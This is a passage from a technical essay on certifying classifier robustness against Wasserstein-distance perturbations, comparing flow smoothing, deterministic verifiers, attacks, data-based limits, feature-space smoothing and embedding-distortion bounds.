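Part of the remaining advantage may come from Levine and Feizi's loose formula. The tight formula raises their best MNIST median by a factor of 1.7. This would reduce the verifier's advantage from a factor of 4 to 2.3, or to 1.6 if the ground distances also differed. The verifier probably certifies larger radii for this small network, but 100 images and one architecture are too few to estimate how much larger.

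The comparison also omits the halved L1 radius for the same network, which would show how much the flow constraints add to the verifier. Lyu and colleagues used FROWN to certify an average L1 radius of 4.23 on pixels for a five-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer. This allows a rough estimate: if pixel values span a range of 1, the halved, normalised radius for a digit with a total mass of 100 is about 0.021.

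That is more than the 0.0132 that Levine and Feizi published and close to the 0.023 from the tight formula, though both of those figures are medians. An ordinary L1 verifier that ignores pixel positions can thus roughly match flow smoothing on a small network. Flow smoothing is nonvacuous relative to pixel smoothing on MNIST, but this estimate gives little reason to think it is nonvacuous relative to deterministic L1 certificates.

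The verifier gives better results on flows. Wegel and colleagues' radii would be about 0.05 if they compared their results with the best published median, or 0.07 if they first converted that median to the L1 ground distance. These values are roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times the halved pixel radius. The estimate is crude because the networks differ, but it suggests that using flows increases the radius beyond what the change of verifier achieves.

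### The cost of depth

A smoothing certificate depends only on the votes, so its proof does not depend on the number of layers. But a verifier has to bound every layer, and the slack in those bounds accumulates. Wegel and colleagues warn that FROWN scales "very badly with depth" and that their own method does too.

The following table gives average L1 radii on pixels that Lyu and colleagues certified for MNIST networks with ReLU activations.

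| Layers × neurons per layer | CROWN radius | FROWN radius | FROWN time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 20 | 3.80 | 4.08 | 1.7 seconds |
| 20 × 20 | 2.39 | 3.11 | 36 seconds |
| 5 × 100 | 3.89 | 4.23 | 13 seconds |
| 7 × 100 | 3.55 | 3.99 | 55 seconds |

Lyu and colleagues trained each network separately, so the deeper networks may be less robust. But FROWN's improvement over CROWN rises from 7% at five layers to 30% at 20 layers in the networks with 20 neurons per layer. Both verifiers bound the same networks, so at least that part of CROWN's loss comes from loose bounds.

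Verifiers have since become much stronger. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) describes a method that is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 edition of an annual verification competition. Like other recent verifiers, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. When one set of bounds is too loose to prove the result, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a ReLU unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately. Each split adds a linear constraint, and the *Clip-and-Verify* method uses these constraints to tighten the bounds throughout the network.

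For one MNIST network, their method verified 76% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, where at most 76.5% could be robust. On a benchmark of networks for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it verified 72% of cases against an upper limit of 78.5%, taking about ten seconds for each. Depth therefore limits verification less than it did in 2021. For a vision transformer, however, the method verified only 61% of cases against an upper limit of 100%.

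Zhou and colleagues do not test transport distances, but their method appears well suited to them. It starts from a box, with an interval for each input, and adds linear constraints. Flows fit this form if we represent them by the 3,024 one-way amounts in Ling and Okada's program. Each amount lies between 0 and ρ, and the L1 ball adds only the constraint that they sum to at most ρ. Zhou and colleagues prove that they can minimise a linear function exactly over a box with one linear constraint, in about the time it takes to sort the inputs.

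Keeping pixels non-negative would add 784 linear constraints, for which they give an iterative method. The verifier would have to apply the limit on the sum from the first layer onwards, since the box alone would bring back the interval obstacle. An experiment could test whether the advantage over smoothing holds on deeper networks.

### Graphs

Deterministic transport certificates also exist for data other than images. Jin, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats*, certify graph classifiers against an attacker who may add or remove edges. A graph could be a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges.

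Two graphs do not share a grid on which mass could move, and renumbering the nodes of a graph does not change it. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance therefore compares distances within each graph. If C_ij is the distance between nodes i and j in one graph and D_pq the distance between p and q in the other, it minimises

Σ (C_ij − D_pq)² P_ip P_jq

over all tables P that match the nodes of one graph to those of the other. P appears twice in each term, so this is not a linear program like W1, and no efficient method is known for finding the minimum in general. Jin and colleagues use an orthogonal version, which allows a different set of matrices P and has a lower bound that a computer can calculate quickly.

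As with the L1 baseline, a certificate needs a lower bound, because the set of graphs whose lower bound is within the attacker's budget includes every allowed graph. Jin and colleagues enlarge this set further to make it convex. They treat each edge as a resistor and measure distances within a graph as electrical resistances, which have a closed formula that they can relax. If the correct class keeps a positive margin everywhere in the enlarged set, the classifier is robust.

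Jin and colleagues tested the method on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. The classifier was a graph network with one linear layer. The attacker could change up to ten edges in total and at most one at each node, within a limit on the orthogonal distance. The certificate proved some graphs robust and an attack proved others vulnerable, leaving fewer than 20% undecided. The certificate is therefore close to the best possible for most of these graphs, though the classifier is very simple. They left out ReLU units because earlier work had found larger gaps with them.

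The trivial comparison here is a certificate that limits only the number of changed edges. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a similar limit, but for attacks on the training data. It counts altered nodes, features and edges and includes no transport cost. Jin and colleagues certified fewer graphs when they raised the distance budget from 1 to 10, and removing the distance limit could not have increased that number. At a budget of 1, their method therefore certifies more graphs than it would with edge limits alone, so the certificate is nonvacuous by this comparison.

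## Upper limits on the radius: attacks and data

Jin and colleagues could judge how good their graph certificate was because they also attacked the same classifier. To judge a certified radius, we need an upper limit to compare it with. That limit must come from either an altered image that the classifier labels differently or a property of the data that constrains every accurate classifier.

### What a successful attack proves

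The distance at which an attack changes the label is a ceiling on the true robust radius. Its ratio to the certified radius has two parts:

attack distance ÷ certified radius = (attack distance ÷ true radius) × (true radius ÷ certified radius).

A perfect attack makes the first bracket 1, and a perfect certificate makes the second 1. An experiment measures only their product, so a ratio of 100 could mean that the certified radius is 1% of the true radius, or that the certificate is tight and the attack uses 100 times the necessary budget. A failed attack gives no upper limit on the radius, since a better one might succeed at the same distance.

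### The attack on flow smoothing

Levine and Feizi attacked the smoothed MNIST classifier that had their best median certified radius, 0.0132 at σ = 0.01. They used the method of Wong and colleagues, a form of projected gradient descent. Each step changes the image in a direction that increases the network's error, then moves the result to a nearby image inside the Wasserstein ball. The attack takes up to 200 steps and enlarges the ball every ten. Levine and Feizi recorded the ball's radius when the label changed.

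A smoothed classifier counts votes, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Levine and Feizi instead used the gradient of the base network's class probabilities, averaged over 128 noisy copies. After each step, they ran the smoothed classifier itself on all 10,000 copies. They counted an abstention as a successful attack, and because they checked after every step, sampling errors had many chances to count as successes too. They therefore describe their accuracies under attack as lower bounds. These bounds apply only to this attack, and a stronger one could reduce the accuracy further.

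The median radius that the smoothed classifier withstood was two orders of magnitude above the certified median, so it must have been around 1, roughly the Wasserstein distance between a digit and the same digit shifted by one pixel. The smoothed classifier also did better than an ordinary network, but at large radii it did worse than a network that Wong and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it again fell between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

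Levine and Feizi concluded that the field needed both better certificates and better attacks. Two groups published better attacks in 2020.

### How weak the earlier attack was

The hardest step is finding the nearest image inside the ball. Wong and colleagues approximate it by adding an entropy term, which favours transport plans that spread mass widely. Wu and colleagues tested the approximation on two random distributions over 400 positions, with a distance of 0.797 between the distributions. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave it exactly 0.5 from the centre. The approximation left it between 0.267 and 0.437 from the centre, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a ball of radius 1, the distribution was already inside and should not have moved, but it ended up between 0.356 and 0.555 from the centre. The approximation pulls every altered image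 back towards the original, so an attack that takes small steps barely moves from its starting point.

Wu and colleagues replaced the approximation with an exact projection. At a radius of 0.005, their attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 65.6% for the earlier attack. The earlier attack reached 65.6% only after retuning, and with its original settings the network kept 85.7% accuracy.

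Hu and colleagues found a different fault in the earlier attack. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so before projection it changes every pixel by the same amount, regardless of how much the pixel affects the network's output. They used the gradient itself and took larger steps, which could change a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass. The mean radius needed to break a standard MNIST network fell from 0.443 to 0.135. They also corrected the projection, but that alone gave a mean of 0.460, so the improvement came from the new steps.

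The two papers can be compared by interpolating their published accuracies to find the radius at which a network is right half the time.

| MNIST network | Measure | Earlier attack | Stronger attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacked by Wu and colleagues | Radius at 50% accuracy | 0.45 | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| Standard network, Hu and colleagues | Mean radius | 0.443 | 0.135 | 3.3 |
| Adversarially trained network, Hu and colleagues | Radius at 50% accuracy | Above 1.28 | 0.10 | Above 12 |

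The first two rows agree closely, although the attacks fix different faults. The third row is more worrying because most of the network's apparent robustness came from the weakness of the attack. Wong and colleagues had trained the network to withstand their own attack, and it was still 71% accurate under that attack at a radius of 1.28. The stronger attack halved its accuracy at a radius of about 0.10, no larger than for a standard network.

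### What this implies for the factor of 100

The ratios in the table show how far a ceiling from the earlier attack can be from the truth. They do not measure the tightness of any certificate, because none of these networks was smoothed. Suppose the smoothed classifier's median under attack was 1.3, or 100 times its certified median. If the attack overstated this by a factor of 3.4, as it did for the standard network, the ceiling would be about 0.39, or 29 times the certified median. If the factor was 12, the ceiling would be 0.11, or 8 times the certified median.

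Only a new attack on the same kind of classifier could show which of these figures is right. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues attacked a flow-smoothed classifier, and no later work appears to have done so for images. There is some reason to expect a large drop, because a gradient averaged over 128 noisy copies contains random error, and taking its sign gives a pixel whose gradient is only error the same weight as a pixel that matters.

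The looseness of the certificate could still account for much of the gap. For a linear classifier whose weights rise evenly across the image, flow smoothing certifies at most 3% of the radius that a verifier can prove. A more than 30-fold gap can therefore arise without any weakness in the attack.

The certified radii on CIFAR-10 look less small when compared with the newer attacks. Wu and colleagues, like Levine and Feizi, measure the budget relative to the total mass of all three channels and use the L2 ground distance, so the two sets of radii are directly comparable. At a radius of 0.001, the exact attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 30.3%. The network's median robust radius is therefore below 0.001, which is less than five times the certified median of 0.000223 for flow smoothing.

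Adversarial training with the stronger attack suggests what a better certificate might aim for. Wu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 56.8% accuracy at a radius of 0.005 and an MNIST network that kept 59.7% at 0.5, against all three attacks they tried. These radii are 22 and 38 times the best certified medians for flow smoothing. The results are not guarantees, and the history of this attack suggests that the figures could fall.

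### Which altered images count

The upper limit an attack gives is the distance from the original image to the altered image it found, which may be smaller than the radius of the ball it searched. Hu and colleagues report that the earlier attack's altered images were often less than half that radius from the original. Levine and Feizi recorded the radius of the ball, so their figures may be too high by a factor of two or more. Computing the actual distance for each altered image would lower the limit without any new attack.

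The attack can also exceed its budget. After projection, the earlier attack clamps every pixel to the range from 0 to 1, and Hu and colleagues note that Levine and Feizi did the same. Clamping removes some of the mass the attack has placed, which can push the image back out of the ball. This rarely mattered while the attack used less than its budget. With stronger steps, the clamped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by over 200%. The upper limit such an image sets on the radius is its distance measured after clamping, so it does not refute a certificate for the intended radius.

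Wu and colleagues avoid the problem with a final projection that keeps the image within both the budget and the pixel range. This weakens the attack. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, accuracy was 42.6% before this step and 63.4% after.

Levine and Feizi's theorem covers every non-negative image with the right total mass, including images with pixels brighter than white. An attack that ignores the upper limit on pixel brightness therefore gives a valid upper bound on the radius the theorem can certify, even though no camera or image file could produce the resulting image. An attack that respects the limit shows what a real attacker could do. Part of the gap between a flow certificate and a realistic attack exists because the certificate also covers impossible images, so a certificate that used the brightness limit could be larger.

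The dimming attack of Hu and colleagues produces images at W1 distance zero from the originals. If the threat model included these images, any original on which the attack succeeds would have a true robust radius of zero, and any positive certificate for it would be false. Requiring equal mass removes this contradiction, but only normalising the input inside the classifier also protects the user. Even then, rounding would leave some error in an ordinary image file, because dimming by a factor of 30 reduces a white pixel to level 8 or 9 out of 255, and rounding the greys slightly alters the normalised image.

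Colour images need one more adjustment because Hu and colleagues normalise the channels separately. For channels of equal mass, an attack radius of 0.03 in their units is about 0.01 in Levine and Feizi's. Comparing the unconverted attack radius with a certified radius from flow smoothing would make the certificate look three times looser than it is.

### A test on electrocardiograms

The only later test of flow smoothing under attack uses heart recordings. W1 has a simple formula for one-dimensional data, so an attack can reduce the distance by following its gradient. Wang and colleagues first limit the change at each time step, then reduce the Wasserstein distance until it is within budget. At the best settings, the attack succeeded on 100% of recordings in one dataset, 62% in another and 74% in a third.

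In two of the datasets, the attack's success rate eventually fell as Wang and colleagues enlarged the Wasserstein ball. A larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one, so a perfect attack's success rate would never fall as the ball grew. The decline shows that the search was missing adversarial examples, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the search space becoming too large.

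They then took recordings that had already fooled the unsmoothed networks and gave them to a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.1. Smoothing restored the correct label for some recordings when the attack's budget was small, but it helped little beyond a radius of 0.06. When they allowed larger changes at each time step, smoothing helped very little at any radius.

It is hard to derive an upper limit from this result. The attacker targeted the unsmoothed network, so the smoothed classifier might fail at a much smaller distance against an attack designed for it. The test also includes only recordings on which the unsmoothed network had failed, which makes smoothing look worse than it would on a full test set. Where the smoothed classifier did fail, the distance is an upper limit only if the classifier had labelled the original recording correctly. Its vote over 100 noisy copies can also be wrong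 by chance.

### Limits set by the data

An attack limits the certified radius of only the classifier it targets, but the data limit the radii of every accurate classifier. Suppose two normalised images x and y belong to different classes and are a distance D apart. The flow that turns one image into another depends only on the difference between them, so the blend (1 − t)x + ty is tD from x and (1 − t)D from y. If a classifier labels both images correctly and its certified radii for them add up to more than D, some blend lies within both radii and would need two different labels, which is impossible. The two radii can therefore add up to at most D.

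Hu and colleagues measured how far common alterations move MNIST images in Wasserstein distance. The average distance was 0.3 for a slight blur, 0.5 for a rotation by 5°, and 1.0 for a shift by 5% of the image's width. None of these normally changes which digit a person sees. But some pairs of different digits may be just as close. If someone could turn an open 4 into a 9 by moving a tenth of its ink five pixels, the distance would be 0.5, and the certified radii of the two images could average at most 0.25. This limit is still 19 times the best median radius from flow smoothing.

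A cruder limit holds for any 28 × 28 images. Every pixel is at most 28 grid steps from a pixel at the centre, so all the mass of any image can move there within a transport distance of 28. All images with a certified radius of 28 or more must therefore share one label. The corresponding limit for the baseline, a halved L1 radius, is 0.5, which is far lower.

Similar reasoning limits the accuracy that any classifier can keep under attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, analyse an attacker who may move each input anywhere within a given neighbourhood. For a finite test set with two classes, we can state the result in terms of pairs:

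1. Link two images of different classes if their neighbourhoods overlap. For Wasserstein balls of radius ε, this happens when the images are at most 2ε apart, because the blend halfway between them lies in both balls.
2. Match linked images into as many separate pairs as possible.
3. Count the pairs. Every classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair, and the best possible classifier fails on exactly that many.

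The matching is an optimal transport plan between the two classes, with a transport cost of 0 between linked images and 1 otherwise. Bhagoji and colleagues applied their method to changes measured by pixel norms and compared the limits with the results of robustly trained networks. For flow smoothing on MNIST, a radius of 0.0132 would link only digits at most 0.026 apart, equivalent to moving 2.6% of the ink by one pixel. Few if any digits of different classes are that similar, so this limit should hardly constrain current certificates.

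A finite test set can make the limit too generous, since two classes may overlap without any two test images being close. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier when classes overlap. Requiring one label throughout a neighbourhood of every input spreads each class out and increases the overlap. For small changes to each pixel on CIFAR-10, they estimate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%; existing methods had reached 62.84% by 2023. The estimate depends on how well they model the distribution of each class, and it does not apply to transport distances. A Wasserstein version would have to spread the classes by moving mass instead.

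### How recent work measures the gap

Recent studies of other distances show how flow smoothing could be tested better. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* reports a mean ratio of attack distance to certified radius of 3.41 and a median of 3.48. Both figures exclude 18 of the 100 inputs, for which the attack reached its search limit of 5.0 without success. The other 82 inputs had a mean certified radius of 0.146. If the excluded inputs had similar radii, their ratios would be at least 34, and including them at that minimum would raise the mean to about 9. The median would change much less, because most ratios were between 2 and 5. A median over all inputs is therefore the safer summary.

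For two inputs, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at 39% of that radius. The paper attributes this to sampling error, which the certificate's confidence level allows. Attacks therefore also test the certificate, because a success inside a certified ball means that the proof or code contains a mistake or that an estimate was unlucky. Too many successes would rule out bad luck as the explanation.

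The usual Gaussian certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the same vote shares, including one that switches abruptly from one class to another, but the outputs of trained networks change more gradually. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a larger radius for base classifiers whose output changes by at most a given amount per unit change in the input, a limit known as the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, this adjustment brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack, so ignoring smoothness explains part of the gap between the two.

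The adjusted radii are not certificates, because Delattre and colleagues estimate the constant by searching near each input and may miss the steepest direction. The simplest provable bound, the product of all the layers' constants, was about 10 billion for one network trained with noise, while the local estimate was 19. The paper's attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly, and it acknowledges that a direct attack would probably lower the measured robustness.

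For flow smoothing, this explanation may account for little of the factor of 100. With Gaussian noise, the adjustment helps most when the vote is close and has almost no effect when p is near 1. The median image at the best MNIST setting has a p of about 0.995, so if Laplace noise behaves the same way, the adjustment would add little to the median radius.

Delattre and colleagues also reduce the loss from sampling. They group the classes, usually into three to five groups, and bound each group separately instead of bounding every rival class by 1 − p. This can certify the top class even when it lacks a majority. The same change might help flow smoothing at the higher noise levels on MNIST where the median certified radius is 0.

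Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the trial-and-error attack with a second proof. Take a classifier with two classes and let m be the margin by which the correct class leads. Let g be the size of the margin's gradient at the input, and let L be a proven bound on how fast that gradient can change. Within distance r, the margin can fall by at most gr + Lr²/2. Moving in the steepest direction makes it fall by at least gr − Lr²/2. Setting each expression equal to m gives a certified radius and a proven ceiling:

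- certified radius = (√(g² + 2Lm) − g)/L
- ceiling = (g − √(g² − 2Lm))/L, provided that g² ≥ 2Lm.

With g = 1 and m = 0.1, the results depend on the curvature bound as follows.

| Curvature bound L | Certified radius | Proven ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.106 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.138 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.200 | 2.4 |
| Above 5 | Below 0.083 | None | None |

When the ceiling exists, the ratio is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4, so the true radius of a two-class input is known to within that factor without running an attack. Entesari and colleagues define the certification gap at a given budget as the share of correctly classified inputs that have neither a sufficient certificate nor a proven attack. Unlike an average ratio, this measure does not require a ceiling for every input.

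Their method needs smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU networks. But it works for any ℓp norm, so it could be applied to flows with the L1 norm. The steepest change would then use a single flow between two neighbouring pixels. This gives a valid upper limit only if the pixel that loses mass holds enough of it, and pixels in the black background of an MNIST digit do not.

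## Smoothing in a learned feature space

Digits of different classes seem to be far enough apart to allow certified radii many times larger than those from flow smoothing. Smoothing in a learned feature space might give larger radii. An encoder, the part of a network that computes features, may turn an image's 150,000 colour values into a few hundred numbers, and images of the same class tend to be close together in this space. A classifier might therefore tolerate more noise in the features than in pixels or flows.

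Researchers use "feature-space smoothing" for two procedures. One adds noise to the features and certifies that the label stays the same under any sufficiently small change to them. The other adds noise to the input image and certifies that the features change little. Levine and Feizi believed that their defence was the first certified one designed for Wasserstein attacks. No method published since appears to certify Wasserstein radii through learned features, so the existing feature-space certificates can only be judged after conversion to Wasserstein radii.

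### Noise on the image, a guarantee on the features

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to the pixels and average the encoder's outputs. The encoder produces vectors of length 1. They compare these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Let c be the average similarity between the features of an image and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. For any altered image within ℓ2 distance ε, the averaged features have a similarity to the original features of at least

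2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided this is positive. The proof treats S like a top-class probability. Gaussian noise limits how fast the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can fall, so the score at the altered image is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ). Undoing the rescaling gives the bound for the inner product of the two vectors. An average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so dividing by that length can only raise a positive similarity.

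With σ = 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.9, S is 0.95 and the similarity stays above 0.5 within a radius of 0.49. The label can stay the same over a larger radius, which is 0.82 if no other class wins until the similarity reaches zero.

Xia and colleagues tested three encoders trained to match images with text. They left the encoders unchanged but added a "booster", which removes noise from the image before encoding and refines the features afterwards. The table gives average ℓ2 radii at σ = 0.5 on 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Both label columns use the booster.

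| Encoder | Features, no booster | Features, booster | Label, through features | Label, ordinary smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

For classification, certifying through the features gives about the same radii as ordinary smoothing, but one certificate for the encoder can serve several tasks, such as matching captions to photographs. The comparison may slightly favour the feature method, because Xia and colleagues describe a confidence bound for ordinary smoothing but not for S.

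They also attacked the features directly. With CLIP, they certified a similarity above 0.5 for 37% of images at a radius of 0.5, while the stronger of their two attacks left 58% of images above that similarity at a radius of 4. As with flow smoothing, the gap may come from a loose certificate or a weak attack.

These are ℓ2 radii in pixel space, so they convert to Wasserstein radii the same way as the Gaussian baseline's. With colour values from 0 to 1, a 224 × 224 colour photograph of medium brightness has a total mass of 75,264. CLIP's average label radius of 0.82 becomes 0.82/(√2 × 75,264), or about 0.000008.

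### Noise on a latent code

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) add noise in a learned space other than the classifier's own feature space. They study concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable concepts, such as a bird's attributes, and derive the label from them. To compare these models with ordinary classifiers, they use an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a latent code into an image.

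They add Gaussian noise to the code, generate an image from each noisy code and let the classifier vote. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies to the code instead of the image. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes, the label is the same for every code within ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The experiments used 1,000 noisy codes per image and five random sets of 200 generated images. Zhang and colleagues kept only images on which the two classifiers agreed and treated their shared answer as the correct label. They averaged the radius only over correctly labelled images. The results for pictures of birds follow.

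| σ | Standard: accuracy (%) | Standard: radius | Concept model: accuracy (%) | Concept model: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2 | 0.0228 | 97.4 | 0.0215 |
| 0.05 | 88.4 | 0.0747 | 84.9 | 0.0672 |
| 0.10 | 81.7 | 0.1034 | 77.2 | 0.0918 |
| 0.30 | 62.4 | 0.1263 | 57.1 | 0.1183 |

The concept model has the smaller radius at every noise level. On an easier dataset with ten classes, both classifiers were 100% accurate and had the same radius, 2.46σ, at the three lower noise levels. This radius did not vary between the five sets, so every image probably received 1,000 identical votes, and the number of samples limited the radius rather than the classifier.

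Zhang and colleagues also certified against changes to the generator's concepts by randomly flipping each concept between present and absent. With a flip probability of 5%, certifying against a single flip requires the leading class to win about 97.4% of the votes. On the bird images, smoothed accuracy was at least 95% at flip probabilities of 5% and 10%, but the certificates covered an average of at most 0.002 flips, so nearly all of them covered none.

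A radius for the latent code covers only images that the generator produces from nearby codes. A code typically has a few hundred numbers and an image has tens of thousands, so most small changes to an image give one that the generator cannot produce. The set of certified images therefore has no volume in the space of all images and contains no Wasserstein ball, however small, so the latent radius R does not imply any positive Wasserstein radius. Zhang and colleagues restrict their conclusions to generated images and say that their tests do not replace those for pixel changes.

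### Converting a feature radius

Now suppose that a classifier adds noise to the features of its own encoder φ, and that its label holds within distance r of φ(x). To turn r into a Wasserstein radius, we need a number L such that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L · W1(x, x′)

for every altered image x′. Any image within Wasserstein distance r/L then has features within r, so the label holds there too. A local bound is enough if it covers the whole ball of radius r/L.

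The feature radius r doesn't bound changes to the image unless we also know L. If we multiply all the features and the noise by 10 and adjust the rest of the network to match, the classifier makes the same predictions, but r becomes ten times as large. L also becomes ten times as large, so r/L, the certified radius for the image, stays the same.

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use this conversion for ℓ2 distance in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They fine-tune a pretrained encoder so that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud in a space of 128 features. Their classifier scores each class by how well its fitted Gaussian matches an input's features.

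The lead of one class over another is a quadratic function of the features, which gives a radius without any random noise. Let m be the winner's lead over the runner-up, let 2c bound how steeply its lead over any rival can fall at the image's features, and let λ ≥ 0 bound the curvature that speeds up the fall. After a move of length r the lead is at least m − 2cr − λr², so the label holds within

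r = m / (c + √(c² + λm)).

This guarantee applies in the feature space. It follows from the formula for the scores and would hold even if the features were not Gaussian.

To get an image radius, Emmanouilidis and colleagues divide by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which they estimate with CLEVER. CLEVER samples gradients near the image and extrapolates to the largest. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large, so the image radius is not proved. The adjusted radii of Delattre and colleagues are not proved either. The theorem's formula also multiplies only the square root by the constant, but the proof requires multiplying the whole denominator. When the constant is large, the printed formula can overstate the radius by up to a factor of two.

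A second guarantee covers the whole dataset. If the true features differ from the fitted Gaussians by a KL divergence of ε, certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than for features drawn from those Gaussians. The drop is at most 5 percentage points for ε = 0.005, but the bound is vacuous once ε reaches 2. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passed a test of normality, which supports the approximation but does not bound ε.

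The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 90.1%, with 78.2% of images reaching an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 40.5% reaching 1.0. At medium brightness, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 converts to a Wasserstein radius of 0.00046. The baseline with uniform noise on pixels certifies 51% of images to 0.00049. This method therefore falls below the baseline at that radius, even if every Lipschitz estimate is right.

### A worked example on MNIST

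Suppose a classifier adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to its features and the leading class has a probability of 0.977. Its feature radius is then 0.5. Suppose also that the encoder's design guarantees that an ℓ2 change of 1 in the image, with pixels from 0 to 1, moves the features by at most 1. This is a strict requirement for a neural network.

A typical digit has a total mass of 100, so moving all of it by one pixel can change the image by up to 100√2 in ℓ2 distance. The guarantee therefore gives L = 141, so the Wasserstein radius is 0.5/141, or 0.0035, just over half the pixel baseline's best median.

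An encoder that first blurs the image has a smaller L. If it replaces each pixel with the average of a 4 × 4 patch, moving mass by one pixel changes eight of the averages, each by a sixteenth of the mass. The ℓ2 change and L are both eight times smaller than without the blur.

| Case | L | Wasserstein radius from r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder without blur | 141 | 0.0035 |
| Needed to match the pixel baseline's best median | 81 | 0.0062 |
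| Needed to match flow smoothing's best median | 38 | 0.0132 |
| Encoder with 4 × 4 blur | 18 | 0.028 |

The last row assumes that r stays at 0.5. But blurring also brings different digits closer together in feature space, which may lower the leading class's probability and therefore r. An experiment would be needed to show whether any gain remains.

More generally, L depends on how much the features change when mass moves from one pixel to its neighbour. Under the L1 ground distance, the largest such change per unit of mass moved, over all relevant images, is a valid L. A verifier could try to bound this rate directly instead of using ℓ2 distance, which ignores how far mass moves.

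A useful encoder must have a small L and also keep images far apart in feature space when they are far apart in Wasserstein distance. A small L is easy to achieve on its own. An encoder that outputs only the image's centre of mass has L = 1, and a constant encoder has L = 0, but their outputs are not enough to distinguish digits.

### Could an ideal encoder exist?

An ideal encoder would make the L1 distance between two feature vectors equal to the Wasserstein distance between the images, so an L1 certificate for the features would also be a Wasserstein certificate with the same radius. Cumulative sums have this property for a single row of pixels, but Wang and colleagues describe smoothing on one-dimensional heart recordings as having limited success.

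Mathematicians measure how far an encoder falls short of this ideal by its distortion, the smallest D for which, after rescaling the features,

W1(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ ≤ D · W1(x, x′)

for all pairs of images. Naor and Schechtman, in *Planar Earthmover is not in L1*, prove that on an n × n grid D must be at least a constant times √(log n). No encoder into L1 can therefore preserve W1 up to a factor that is independent of the grid's size. This holds for any number of features and for nonlinear encoders as well as linear ones. It also covers features compared by ℓ2 distance, because L1 contains an exact copy of every ℓ2 space.

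*Lower Estimates for L1-Distortion of Transportation Cost Spaces* (Gartland and Ostrovskii, 2026) raises the lower bound to a constant times log n, which matches the best known encoders up to a constant. The proof divides the grid into 1 square, then 4, then 16, and so on, and places a cross in each square. Mass moves from the vertical bar of each cross to the horizontal bar. Each level has four times as many crosses as the one before, and each cross has about a quarter of the transport cost, so the total transport cost is about the same at every level.

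Reversing the direction of some crosses hardly changes the transport cost, because the crosses are too far apart for moving mass between them to reduce it much. In an L1 feature space, however, the typical lengths of these combinations add up, over all levels, to at most a fixed multiple of the encoder's largest stretch. The stretch must therefore grow with the number of levels, which is proportional to log n. *L1-Distortion of Earth Mover Distances and Transportation Cost Spaces* (Gartland, Ostrovskii and colleagues, 2026) proves the same growth for grids of any dimension, which would include three-dimensional scans.

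These theorems describe very large grids. Distortion is always at least 1, so a lower bound is informative only if it exceeds 1. The explicit bound in Naor and Schechtman's proof does so only when n has more than 35,000 digits, and for 28 × 28 pixels it is 0.006. Gartland and Ostrovskii's constants also give a bound below 1 on a 17 × 17 grid, the largest of their grids that fits inside an MNIST image. So neither result rules out a low-distortion encoder for MNIST.

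A small example rules out a perfect one. In a 2 × 2 image with half the mass on each of two pixels, those pixels form either a side (the top row, bottom row, left column or right column) or one of the two diagonals. Under the L1 ground distance, any two sides are 1 apart, the two diagonals are 1 apart, and each diagonal is ½ from each side.

Let the two diagonals form one group and any three of the sides form another. The distances within the groups add up to 1 + 3 = 4, and the six distances between the groups add up to 3. In an L1 space, however, the distances within a group of two points and a group of three can never add up to more than the distances between the groups. An encoder must therefore have a distortion of at least 4/3 on these images. Every image with at least two rows and two columns contains a 2 × 2 block, so no exact encoder into L1 exists for any of them.

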